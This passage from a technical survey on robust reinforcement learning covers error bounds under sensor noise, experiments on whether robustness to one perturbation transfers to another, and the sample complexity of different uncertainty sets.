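where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This constant is slightly too small. The proof averages the immediate loss over the states that the agent visits, but omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) that turns a per-step average into a discounted total. With that factor restored, the constant is 2R_max/(1 − γ)². This equals ΔR/(1 − γ)² if rewards range from −R_max to R_max, and is twice as large if they range from 0 to R_max.

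A small example confirms the error. In a good state, the right action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while the wrong action gives −1 and leads to a bad state, where the agent receives −1 at every step forever. The policy always takes the right action in the good state. In the bad state, where the choice makes no difference, it takes the wrong action with probability 0.001. If the adversary shows the agent the bad state whenever the agent is in the good one, the return for γ = 0.9 falls from 10 to 9.802. The loss of 0.198 exceeds the published bound of 0.182 but not the corrected bound of 0.2.

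### Every kernel that confuses only nearby states

The quantity η depends on the noise kernel, which the designer may not know. It is enough to know how far off the sensor can be, provided the policy is smooth. Suppose that the action probabilities in two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, and that the sensor never reports a state more than r away from the true one. Each row of π that enters the disturbed policy's average is then within Lr of the intended row, and so is the average itself. Therefore

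J(π) − J(⟨π,T⟩) ≤ ΔR × Lr/(1 − γ)²

for every such kernel, random or adversarial. For random noise, r can be the average error in the worst state instead of the maximum, so an occasional wild reading does little harm.

The regret of a nearly constant policy is bounded however large the sensor's errors are. If the action probabilities in every state are within *a* of a single distribution, those in any two states differ by at most 2*a*, and the regret is at most 2*a*ΔR/(1 − γ)² under any kernel. Where the guarantee for lexicographic training holds, the total loss relative to the noise-free optimum that training would otherwise reach is at most this bound plus the training's tolerance ε.

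*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) computes a bound on L for neural-network policies from the sizes of the weights in each layer. Setting weights to zero cannot raise this bound on L, so pruning a network never worsens its certified bound. The paper reuses Zhang and colleagues' constant, but correcting it would not affect this conclusion. In three simulated control tasks, pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25 per cent while keeping at least 95 per cent of the original return.

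The title of their paper claims more than the theorem proves. Reducing the upper bound on the loss does not necessarily reduce the loss itself, and Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. In the extreme case, removing all of a network's weights and leaving only constant offsets produces a constant policy, which has zero regret but may be useless.

Smoothness is a strong condition, because a good policy often changes abruptly. The best policy in the warehouse always hurries in zone 2 and always creeps in zone 3. Under neighbour noise, η is 0.1, and with rewards between −1 and 1 the bound is 20, which is the largest possible difference in return. The actual regret is 0.5. The bound allows for a wrong action that ruins the rest of the run, but in the warehouse a wrong action lowers the return by only 0.5 in an aisle and 1.5 on a ramp.

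*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring smooth costs and dynamics instead of a smooth policy. The agent estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were exact. Its policy can switch abruptly between actions because, in a smooth problem, the best action in one state is nearly best in nearby states. The paper bounds the loss relative to the best policy that can use the whole history of observations.

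Suppose a task lasts ten steps with costs between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose also that moving the state by one metre changes the cost of a step by at most 0.1 and the distribution of the next state by at most one metre in Wasserstein distance. If the agent uses raw sensor readings that are never more than r metres off, the theorem limits the loss to 20r. For an error of five centimetres, the loss is at most 1, compared with a maximum total cost of 10. The bound is proportional to r but grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

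The ledge path does not meet the smoothness condition, because a few centimetres can separate a safe step from a fall. Bozkurt and colleagues also warn against acting on estimates when the agent can give up some reward to learn the true state. An agent that treats its estimate as exact will never give up reward for that information, even when a little would be enough.

Sensors and dynamics can also be wrong at the same time. The standard bounds then add up to ΔR × (γδ + η)/(1 − γ)², which is 1.9 out of 10 for ΔR = 1, γ = 0.9 and two errors of 0.01. For long-run average cost, *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) bounds the loss from using a policy that is optimal for an approximate model when both the transition kernel and the observation channel differ from the real ones.

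## Whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to others

Many bounds on the loss caused by a wrong transition kernel are close to the largest possible loss, so they are of little use for predicting how a trained agent will cope with an unexpected disturbance. Researchers have tested this directly by training agents against one perturbation and exposing them to another.

### Two noise kernels on the same grids

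Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their lexicographic method, LRPG, in three small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent must reach a target without stepping into lava. In DynamicObstacles, it must avoid moving obstacles. The agent sees a seven-by-seven window of squares, with objects encoded as whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the noise adds a random amount to these numbers. Uniform noise changes them by up to 2 in either direction, or up to 1.5 in LavaCrossing. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with parameter 0.5.

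They trained agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with LRPG on top of PPO, using either Gaussian or uniform noise as the design kernel. They compared these with SA-PPO, which uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty to make an agent act similarly in states that an adversary could make it confuse. They trained ten agents with each method and reported the median agent's score.

| Environment | Test noise | Ordinary PPO | LRPG, Gaussian | LRPG, uniform | SA-PPO |
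|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap | Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LavaCrossing | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
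| DynamicObstacles | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles | Uniform | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles | Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles | Adversarial | −0.49 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In LavaCrossing under uniform noise, training with the correct kernel raised the score from 0.50 to 0.92. Training with the wrong one raised it to 0.89, which is 93 per cent of the improvement. In DynamicObstacles, the wrong kernel gave only 70 per cent of the improvement, scoring 0.61 against 0.77 for the correct one. That gap is not much larger than the stated margins of about 0.1 on each score.

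The mismatch between training and test noise did harm in only one direction. Under Gaussian noise, agents trained with uniform noise did at least as well as those trained with the correct kernel in all three environments, probably because the uniform noise is stronger. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that a disturbance below 0.5 would probably not confuse the agent, because the codes are whole numbers. Uniform noise of up to 2 exceeds 0.5 three-quarters of the time. Gaussian noise does so about a third of the time if its parameter is a standard deviation, and just under half the time if it is a variance.

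The two kernels are also very similar, since both add symmetrical random errors to the same numbers. A sensor that consistently reported lava as floor would be a harder test.

Robustness to random noise carried over only partly to an adversary that chooses the observations. In LavaCrossing, the adversary reduced ordinary PPO's score to zero, while the two LRPG agents scored 0.38 and 0.50 and SA-PPO scored 0.82. When LRPG used A2C instead of PPO, it scored 0.01 and 0.04 in the same test, no better than ordinary A2C at 0.06.

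In the other direction, SA-PPO did better than ordinary PPO under random noise in every environment, but worse than LRPG. If anything, this comparison favours SA-PPO, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried three strengths of its penalty and reported the best result for each table entry, so a single SA-PPO agent might not reach all the scores in its column.

The LRPG experiments set the tolerance ε to 0.99 of the noise-free return "to deviate as little as possible" from it. Under LRPG's formula, this would let the agent give up 99 per cent of that return, so 0.99 was presumably meant to be the fraction it should keep. Without noise, the PPO agents' return fell by at most 0.02.

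### Two models of disturbed actions

Tessler and colleagues call their two kinds of action disturbance the probabilistic and the noisy model. In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the noisy model, the adversary interferes at every step but only slightly. If the agent chooses b and the adversary chooses b̄, the action carried out is

(1 − α) × b + α × b̄.

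The two models can require different policies. Suppose a robot chooses a sideways position between −1 and 1 for a single step, and α = 0.1. Its reward equals the position where it ends up, but beyond 0.55 it goes over a ledge and receives −10. In the probabilistic model, the adversary throws it over the ledge one time in ten whatever it chooses, so the robot gains nothing by staying back from the ledge and should choose 0.55. In the noisy model, the adversary can push it only a short way, so the best fixed choice is 0.5, the highest position from which no push can send it over.

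| Chosen position | Worst case, probabilistic model | Worst case, noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.505 | −10 |
| 0.50 | −0.550 | 0.35 |

Robustness carries over in only one direction here. The policy for the noisy model loses just 0.045 in the probabilistic model, but a robot using the policy for the probabilistic model falls off the ledge in the noisy one. A robot that prepared for the worse of the two adversaries would also choose 0.5.

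Tessler and colleagues also prove that the probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while the noisy model may not. Suppose there is no ledge, and the reward is the square of the robot's distance from a post at position 0. If the robot always steers to 1, the noisy adversary can pull it back to 0.8, which leaves a reward of 0.64. If the robot tosses a coin between −1 and 1, the adversary cannot tell which way to push, and the average reward is at least 0.81. Against the probabilistic adversary, both policies guarantee 0.9.

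### From disturbed actions to faulty sensors

Training in the probabilistic model also gives a guarantee against some sensor faults. Suppose the sensor reports the true state with probability at least 1 − α in every state. The agent then draws its action from the policy's distribution for the true state with at least that probability, and otherwise from its distributions for other states. The adversary in the probabilistic model could choose the same mixture of actions, so the return with the faulty sensor is at least the policy's worst-case return in that model.

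In the warehouse with four zones, neighbour noise leaves the sensor correct at least 70 per cent of the time, so α = 0.3 is enough. An adversary of that strength would reduce the return of the best noise-free policy from 7.5 to 4.5. This lower bound is valid but loose, since the actual return under neighbour noise is 7.0. For noise that alters every reading a little, as in the MiniGrid tests, the guarantee is uninformative because the sensor almost never reports the exact state.

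The guarantee does not work in reverse, since the robot that always creeps is immune to sensor faults but not to motor faults.

### Disturbed actions and unfamiliar masses

Tessler and colleagues expected the probabilistic model to prepare a robot for sudden pushes and the noisy model to prepare it for a change in mass, which acts like a constant force. They trained agents with both models in simulated control tasks and compared them with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They tested the agents with masses not used in training and replaced some of the chosen actions with random ones.

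In most tasks, agents trained with either the probabilistic or the noisy perturbation model were more robust than the DDPG agents, and they also did better without any disturbance. But the type of disturbance did not reliably predict which model would do better. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the probabilistic model did better than the noisy one, although the main comparison there changed only the mass. Across the other tasks, neither model was consistently better.

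The probabilistic model failed on InvertedPendulum, where the agent must balance a pole, and did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on Hopper, and an adversary that is too strong may prevent the agent from learning the task at all. The tuning also weakens the evidence from Hopper, because they chose the settings by testing on altered masses.

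One further experiment bears on why robustness carries over. The adversary influenced the learning updates but not the actions the agent took while collecting data. With the noisy model, most of the improvement remained, which suggests that some of the benefit came from a general regularising effect and not from practice with the disturbance itself. With the probabilistic model, the agent needed the adversary to influence both the updates and the actions.

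### Forces as a substitute for everything else

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that one perturbation can stand in for many. They reasoned that a designer cannot list every way a simulator may differ from the world, but can treat the differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the points of contact.

Robustness to one perturbation carries over to another if the first can reproduce the effect of the second. Suppose a robot pushes a 10-kilogram cart with a force of 20 newtons, so the cart accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the cart actually weighs 12.5 kilograms, it accelerates at 1.6, just as the lighter cart would if a 4-newton force opposed the push. An adversary that can apply 4 newtons to the cart can therefore reproduce the effect of the extra weight, so a policy's worst-case return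 against that adversary is a lower bound on its return with the heavier cart. There is no such guarantee if the adversary is limited to 3 newtons or can push only on some other part of the machine.

Pinto and colleagues alternate between training the agent against a fixed adversary and training the adversary to apply forces that make the agent fail. In their simulations, the adversary could push the centre of a pendulum, the foot of a hopping robot or both feet of a walking robot. The designer sets the maximum force, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

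Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task against an adversary that applied forces, each from a different random start, and compared them with agents that used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In four of the five tasks, the agents trained against forces earned a higher average reward even when nothing disturbed them, and on the pendulum the two methods were about equal. They also report that their agents generalised much better to changed masses and friction. This shows transfer from one perturbation to another, but only in comparison with agents trained without any perturbation.

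The usual alternative at the time was domain randomisation, which averages over quantities such as mass and friction. It needs no adversary, but the designer must choose what to vary and over what range.

### What later work found about force training

Pinto and colleagues reported that their method made training more stable, though they warned that very large forces made it less stable. Later researchers found instability to be a serious problem. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) write that the adversary can learn faster than the agent, apply overly aggressive forces and prevent the agent from improving. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) makes the more general criticism that earlier methods with force, action or observation adversaries all assume a well-chosen uncertainty set. It aims to train agents that suit the real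 environment even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard variations.

Lee and Lee restrain the adversary by changing its objective. Instead of the agent's total cost, it maximises

total cost / total squared force,

with both totals discounted. Doubling every force multiplies the denominator by four, so the adversary gains from it only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The designer does not have to set a penalty for large forces. Lee and Lee state that the ratio, which they borrow in spirit from classical robust control, comes with no formal guarantee of robustness.

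They trained with forces alone and tested with both forces and altered masses. The task was to balance one pole or two linked poles on a cart, and the methods compared included domain randomisation. With two poles, where a fall ends the run with a penalty, their method had the lowest cost at every force level, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine mass settings. With one pole, where a fall does not end the run, its advantage was smaller.

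So robustness to forces carried over to masses, but unevenly, even between two closely related tasks. The result concerns how the methods rank against each other, and a method can have the lowest cost at an unfamiliar mass even if its cost has risen sharply.

### When adversarial training makes agents more fragile

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), which tested three groups of agents that play Atari games from screen images. One group was trained with SA-DDQN and another with RADIAL. Both methods prepare the agent for an adversary that can change each image by a small, bounded amount. SA-DDQN applies the penalty of Zhang and colleagues to a standard learning algorithm, and RADIAL computes how much such changes could alter the agent's estimates of its future reward. The third group had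 ordinary training.

Korkmaz did not test them with adversarial changes but with slight versions of ordinary ones, such as a brighter picture, a rotation of a degree or two, or a shift of one or two pixels. The measure of harm is

impact = (normal score − disturbed score) / (normal score − lowest possible score),

so 0 means no harm and 1 means complete failure. The table gives the impact in two games, averaged over ten runs.

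| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
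| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures show that adversarial training gave little protection against most of the changes. They do not show that it did harm, because nearly every agent failed almost completely, so their results could hardly differ. SA-DDQN did better than ordinary training in five of the twelve comparisons, sometimes only slightly, and worse in four. In BankHeist, blur destroyed the ordinary agent's performance but barely affected the SA-DDQN agent's.

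The claim that ordinary agents are more robust is based on a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected an ordinary agent's. Ordinary agents also did better over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

Korkmaz explains this through spatial frequency. Adversarial changes mainly add fine detail (high frequencies), while a change in brightness affects the whole image. An agent that trains only against fine detail may become more sensitive to other kinds of change. The measurements confirm that the changes occupy different frequency bands, but they do not test whether this difference causes the failures.

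Defenders of adversarial training can reply that its guarantees do not cover such changes. If the adversary may alter each pixel by at most 1 level, a picture 20 levels brighter lies outside the perturbation set, and no guarantee applies. The designer could add brightened and rotated images to the set, but would have to think of these changes in advance, as the first view on choosing a perturbation model requires. The reply also does not explain why the adversarially trained agents did worse than agents with no robust training.

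The MiniGrid results partly fit this account. SA-PPO agents outperformed ordinary ones under random noise, which alters each number separately, much as an adversary does. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) cites Korkmaz's concerns and tries to detect adversarial changes instead of training the agent to withstand them.

### Robustness added after training

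All of these methods require the designer to choose the perturbation before training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, postpone the choice until the agent is in use. They start with an agent that has already learned a policy, a value function and a model that predicts the next state, all without any disturbance. Before each action, the method works as follows:

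1. It uses the learned model to simulate several steps ahead under various candidate actions.
2. After each simulated step, it moves the predicted state a short distance, at most r, in the direction that lowers its value most.
3. It stops a simulation early when several versions of the learned model disagree about what happens next, because the predictions are then unreliable.
4. It chooses the action that does best in these pessimistic simulations.

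The designer can change r at any time without retraining. If the method looks only one step ahead, it applies one robust Bellman update to the ordinary value function. This is no longer true with longer simulations, because the adversary lowers the ordinary value rather than the robust one. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee.

The method guards against shifted states, but the researchers altered the physics to test whether its protection carried over. They varied the torso mass and friction of the hopping robot, and the damping and gear ratio of a robot arm. With five trained agents per task and 20 runs for each, performance declined less with the method than without it in every case, including when two changes were made at once.

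They also ran the simulations without the pessimistic shifts. On the hopping robot, this often removed the whole benefit. On the arm, planning ahead helped considerably by itself, so not all of the improvement there came from the perturbation model. Without the early stopping rule, the arm did worse than with no planning.

The choice of radius r still mattered. On the hopping robot, values from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance fell at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues adjusted the settings until robustness stopped improving, which suggests they used disturbed environments for tuning as well as testing.

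Computing time is another limit. On a fast graphics processor, each decision for the hopping robot took 0.09 seconds with 20-step simulations. The reported setting for that robot was 40 steps, which would take longer.

### Combinations that nobody in these studies tested

| Training perturbation | Test perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random observation noise | Other random noise of the same type | Most of the benefit carried over |
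| Random observation noise | Adversarial observations | Partly with PPO, unreliably with A2C |
| Adversarial observations | Random observation noise | Partly |
| Adversarial image changes | Brightness, rotation and similar changes | Mostly failed, apart from blur |
| Adversarial actions | Mass | Usually carried over, but failed on one pole-balancing task |
| Adversarial forces | Mass | Carried over, unevenly between tasks |
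| Shifted predicted states | Mass, friction, damping, gear ratio | Carried over in both tasks |

In each case where robustness carried over, both perturbations affected what the agent observes or both affected what happens to it. None of these experiments trained an agent against observation noise and then changed the dynamics, or the reverse. None tested whether robustness to wrong rewards carries over to other perturbations.

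Robustness to perturbed observations may not carry over to perturbed dynamics, or vice versa, because the two can require opposite policies. Suppose a robot tries to stay on the centre line of a path. At each step, it measures its distance from the line and corrects a fraction k of the measured distance. If the sensor is noisy, a small k is best because the robot hardly reacts to false readings. If the sensor is accurate but gusts of wind push the robot, k = 1 is best because it cancels each push at once.

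The table gives the long-run average of the squared distance from the line. The sensor errors and the pushes are random and independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Fraction corrected | Sensor noise only | Pushes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.26 | 5.32 |
| 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A robot trained only for sensor noise would correct as little as possible, so wind would carry it far from the line. At k = 0.1, its error from pushes is already more than five times the minimum. Training for both disturbances leads to a k of about 0.62, which is not the best value for either one alone. Real tasks may be less clear-cut, but an agent that has learned to give less weight to its sensor readings will generally be slower to detect a push. Researchers could use the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, which covers both kinds of disturbance, to measure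 how large this conflict is in practice.

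## How the choice changes the data needed to learn

Robust value iteration converges at the same rate for every rectangular set, but this result assumes that the designer knows the nominal transition probabilities. A learner that has only samples from the nominal environment must estimate them, and how much the estimation errors can shift the worst case depends on the set.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with a chosen probability, a policy whose robust value is within a chosen distance ε of the optimum from every starting state. The optimum is the highest robust value for the designer's set.

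The learner can get samples from three sources. With a simulator, it can sample a next state for any state and action, any number of times. With a fixed dataset, it has only the transitions already recorded. With live interaction, it acts in the nominal environment and sees only the states it reaches there.

### Estimating an average instead of a distribution

With a simulator, the usual method is to draw N next states for each state-action pair, treat their frequencies as the nominal model, and run robust value iteration. This needs less data than the confidence regions described earlier, for which the dataset must grow with the square of the number of states. Because the designer fixes the radius in advance, the learner only has to estimate the worst-case average of one function, the value of the next state, and can do so without estimating every probability accurately.

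Xu and colleagues prove this for tasks that last H steps, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For a total variation set, the argument is:

1. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and draws fresh samples for each step. The values of the later states therefore do not depend on the samples it is about to average.
2. These values lie between 0 and H, so N samples give the worst-case average with an error of about H/√N. The number of states affects this error only through a logarithm.
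3. The errors add up over the H steps, so the final policy loses at most about 2H × H/√N.

N must be about H⁴/ε² to bring this loss below ε. There are S × A × H combinations of state, action and step, so the total is about SAH⁵/ε². Earlier proofs required the estimate to be accurate for every possible value function at once, which multiplied the total by another factor of S.

### Bounds for a simulator

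For discounted rewards, let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Non-robust learning needs about SAH³/ε² samples. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found that whether robust learning needs more or fewer samples depends on the uncertainty set.

The table gives the bounds for sa-rectangular sets with radius σ. The entries omit constants, logarithms and, except where stated, a factor of SA/ε². The upper bound is a number of samples with which a known method succeeds on every problem. Any method given fewer samples than the lower bound fails on some problem, though a particular problem may need far fewer. Here p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, and B is the largest distance between two states.

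| Set | Radius σ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0 | H³ | H³ |
| Total variation | Up to 1/H | H³ | H³ |
| Total variation | 1/H to 1 | H²/σ | H²/σ |
| Chi-square | Up to 1/H² | H³ | H³ |
| Chi-square | 1/H² to 1 | H³ + H⁴σ | H⁴√σ |
| Chi-square | Above 1 | H⁴σ | H⁴σ |
| KL | Up to 1/H | H³ | H³ × (1 + min{e^(2σ/p), √σ/p, 1/p}) + H⁴√σ |
| KL | 1/H to 1 | Largest of H³, H⁴σe^σ and H²σ²/p | As above |
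| KL | 1 to ln(1/p) | As above | H³/p + H⁴e^σ |
| KL | Above ln(1/p) | SA/p in total, for any ε | SA/p in total, for any ε |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | Any | None given | H⁴ × (B + σ)²/σ² |

The total variation bounds come from Shi and colleagues, the chi-square upper bounds from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the KL bounds from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026).

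The Wasserstein bound is converted from Xu and colleagues' result for tasks with H steps. It has one fewer factor of H because the transition probabilities no longer change from step to step. The bound grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, even though the problem at radius zero is ordinary reinforcement learning. So the bound is large at small radii because of a weakness in the proof, not because the problem is hard.

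Balls in other norms need about as much data as total variation balls. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) matched the H³ rate of ordinary learning for L_p balls, but only for very small radii. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the radius of an L2 ball can be at most 0.0005. Wang, Bastian and colleagues report that later work proved the total variation rate for L_p balls.

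### Why total variation can need less data

Under total variation, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state from any state, which limits how much better one state can be than another. For a given policy, let M be the highest robust value of any state and m the lowest.

1. In every state, the adversary can follow the nominal kernel with probability 1 − σ and move the agent to the worst state with probability σ. This kernel is within total variation distance σ of the nominal one.
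2. The best state is therefore worth at most 1 + γ(1 − σ)M + γσm.
3. Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)).

For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the values of any two states differ by at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 in ordinary reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound.

A sampling error makes the learner put too much probability on some next states and too little on others. If the next states have similar values, the error does little harm. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples for each state-action pair is proportional to H² times the largest difference in value between next states. In ordinary learning this difference can be as large as H, which gives H³. Under total variation it is at most about 1/σ, which gives H²/σ.

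The argument requires the adversary to have the full radius in every state. If some states had a radius of zero, step 1 would fail there, and the differences in value could be large again. The result also does not carry over to long-run average reward, for which *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes: Minimax-Optimal Learning via Plug-in Reductions* (2026) proves a lower bound proportional to SA × (K + σK²)/ε², where K measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward. With K = 10 and σ = 0.1, the second term doubles the bound. The paper contrasts this with a discounted result in which every state-action pair has the same radius and robustness can reduce the number of samples needed.

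### Why chi-square and KL can need more

A chi-square adversary lowers the average value by an amount that depends on the value's standard deviation, so the learner has to estimate both the average and the standard deviation. The standard deviation is sensitive to rare outcomes, because an accident with probability 0.0001 contributes in proportion to the square root of that probability, 0.01. A KL adversary can increase the probability of a rare accident even more.

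The earlier action leads to a state worth 10, but with nominal probability 0.001 it ends at a ledge worth 0. The learner draws 1,000 samples of this action. The table shows what the learner would infer about the action from how many of them end at the ledge, with a radius of 0.1 for each uncertainty set.

| Falls seen | Chance of seeing this | No robustness | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
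| 0 | 0.37 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 9.89 | 9.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 9.98 | 8.98 | 9.84 | 9.54 |

The middle row contains the correct values. More than a third of the time, the learner sees no falls and treats them as impossible. It then overestimates the worst-case value by 0.01 under total variation, 0.11 under chi-square and 0.37 under KL. The total variation adversary can cause a fall with probability 0.1 regardless of the data, so seeing one more or one fewer fall hardly changes the result.

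For a chi-square radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs H times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. For radii between roughly 5 and a million, their lower bound falls below the number of samples ordinary learning needs, which left open whether robust learning could need fewer samples in that range. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* shows that a chi-square set never reduces the number of samples needed.

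### What the new KL bounds improve

KL sets took longer to analyse. Early upper bounds contained a factor of e^H, which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later proofs replaced it with powers of 1/p, and the best previous bound was SAH⁴/(pε²). That bound was too loose for very small radii, where the problem becomes ordinary learning and should need only SAH³/ε² samples.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues fix this with a bound that matches the one for ordinary learning when the radius is below both 1/H² and p. For any radius up to 1, it improves on the previous bound by at least a factor of about H or 1/p, whichever is smaller. The main new step is to bound the sampling error using the variance of the value under the worst-case kernel.

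They also found that once the radius reaches ln(1/p), the learner only needs to know which outcomes can occur, not how likely each one is. The KL divergence of a kernel that always leads to one particular next state is the logarithm of one over that state's nominal probability, so at this radius the adversary can send the agent to the worst possible next state every time. If p = 0.001, the threshold is a radius of 6.9, and from there about 1,000 samples per pair are enough for any ε and any γ.

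For smaller radii, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Wang, Bastian and colleagues write in their introduction that this gap is at most the larger of H and 1/(Hp), but the bounds in their tables can differ by more. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.0001 and a radius just below 0.01, the formula gives 100, while the bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

### A comparison in numbers

The next table applies the bounds to γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and ε = 0.01. For KL, p is 0.001. For Wasserstein, the states lie on a line eight metres long. The numbers are samples per state-action pair and omit constants and logarithms, so only large differences between rows are meaningful, and a designer cannot use them to decide how many samples to collect.

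| Set | Lower bound | Upper bound | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Total variation | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 11 to 32 |
| KL | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹² | 11 to 350 |
| Wasserstein | None given | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | At most 660,000 |

The previous KL bound would have given 10¹⁵. Matching the sets by coverage instead of radius ranks them in the same order. With γ = 0.99 and the earlier radii, which are just large enough to include a fair coin in the gambler's problem, total variation needs a twentieth as many samples as ordinary learning. The lower bounds for chi-square and KL are 20 times and 9 times the ordinary requirement, respectively.

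Experiments have not yet tested this ranking. Xu and colleagues trained policies for the gambler's problem with between 100 and 5,000 samples per pair, and the loss shrank for all four sets as the number of samples increased. But they divided each set's losses by that set's largest loss, so their plot does not show which set needed the least data.

Total variation also has no advantage in the known bounds for methods that do not store a transition model. Such methods suit large problems, but a small sample gives a biased estimate of the worst case. Earlier algorithms removed the bias by occasionally drawing a very large batch, which made the expected batch size infinite. Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, cap the batch size and accept a small bias. Their upper bound is SAH⁵/ε² for both total variation and chi-square, and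 1/p² times as much for KL. There are no matching lower bounds, so one cannot tell from these bounds whether total variation and chi-square sets are equally hard for such methods.

### Fixed datasets

A fixed dataset may contain few examples of some state-action pairs. Shi and colleagues show that their upper bounds on the data needed still hold if SA, the number of pairs, is replaced with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data from the rarest pair. If 500 pairs are recorded equally often, 1/μ is 500 and the bounds stay the same. If the rarest of those pairs supplies only one transition in 10,000, the bounds become 20 times as large.

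The dataset doesn't have to cover every action if it covers those of a good policy. For KL sets with a small radius and tasks of H steps, Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, prove a lower bound proportional to CSH⁴/ε², which doesn't include the number of actions. The coefficient C measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions of the robust-optimal policy, including those it would meet under perturbed kernels. Even a large dataset from calm days may therefore be insufficient, because in a storm the robot would spend its time in other places.

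The designer may also want the set to shrink as data arrive, so that it works as a confidence region. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* shows that, for a Wasserstein set of this kind and a disturbance vector with m ≥ 3 components, the number of samples needed to reach error ε grows in proportion to (1/ε)^m. Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples for m = 3 and 64 times as many for m = 6, compared with 4 times as many when the radius is fixed.

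### States that live interaction never shows

Learning from live interaction can fail completely, because the worst case may depend on states that the nominal environment never reaches. Suppose there is a pit that the robot never enters during training. The robot's next state is normally worth 20. The pit has two exits, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and the robot does not know which is which. A total variation adversary with radius 0.1 can put the robot in the pit with probability 0.1.

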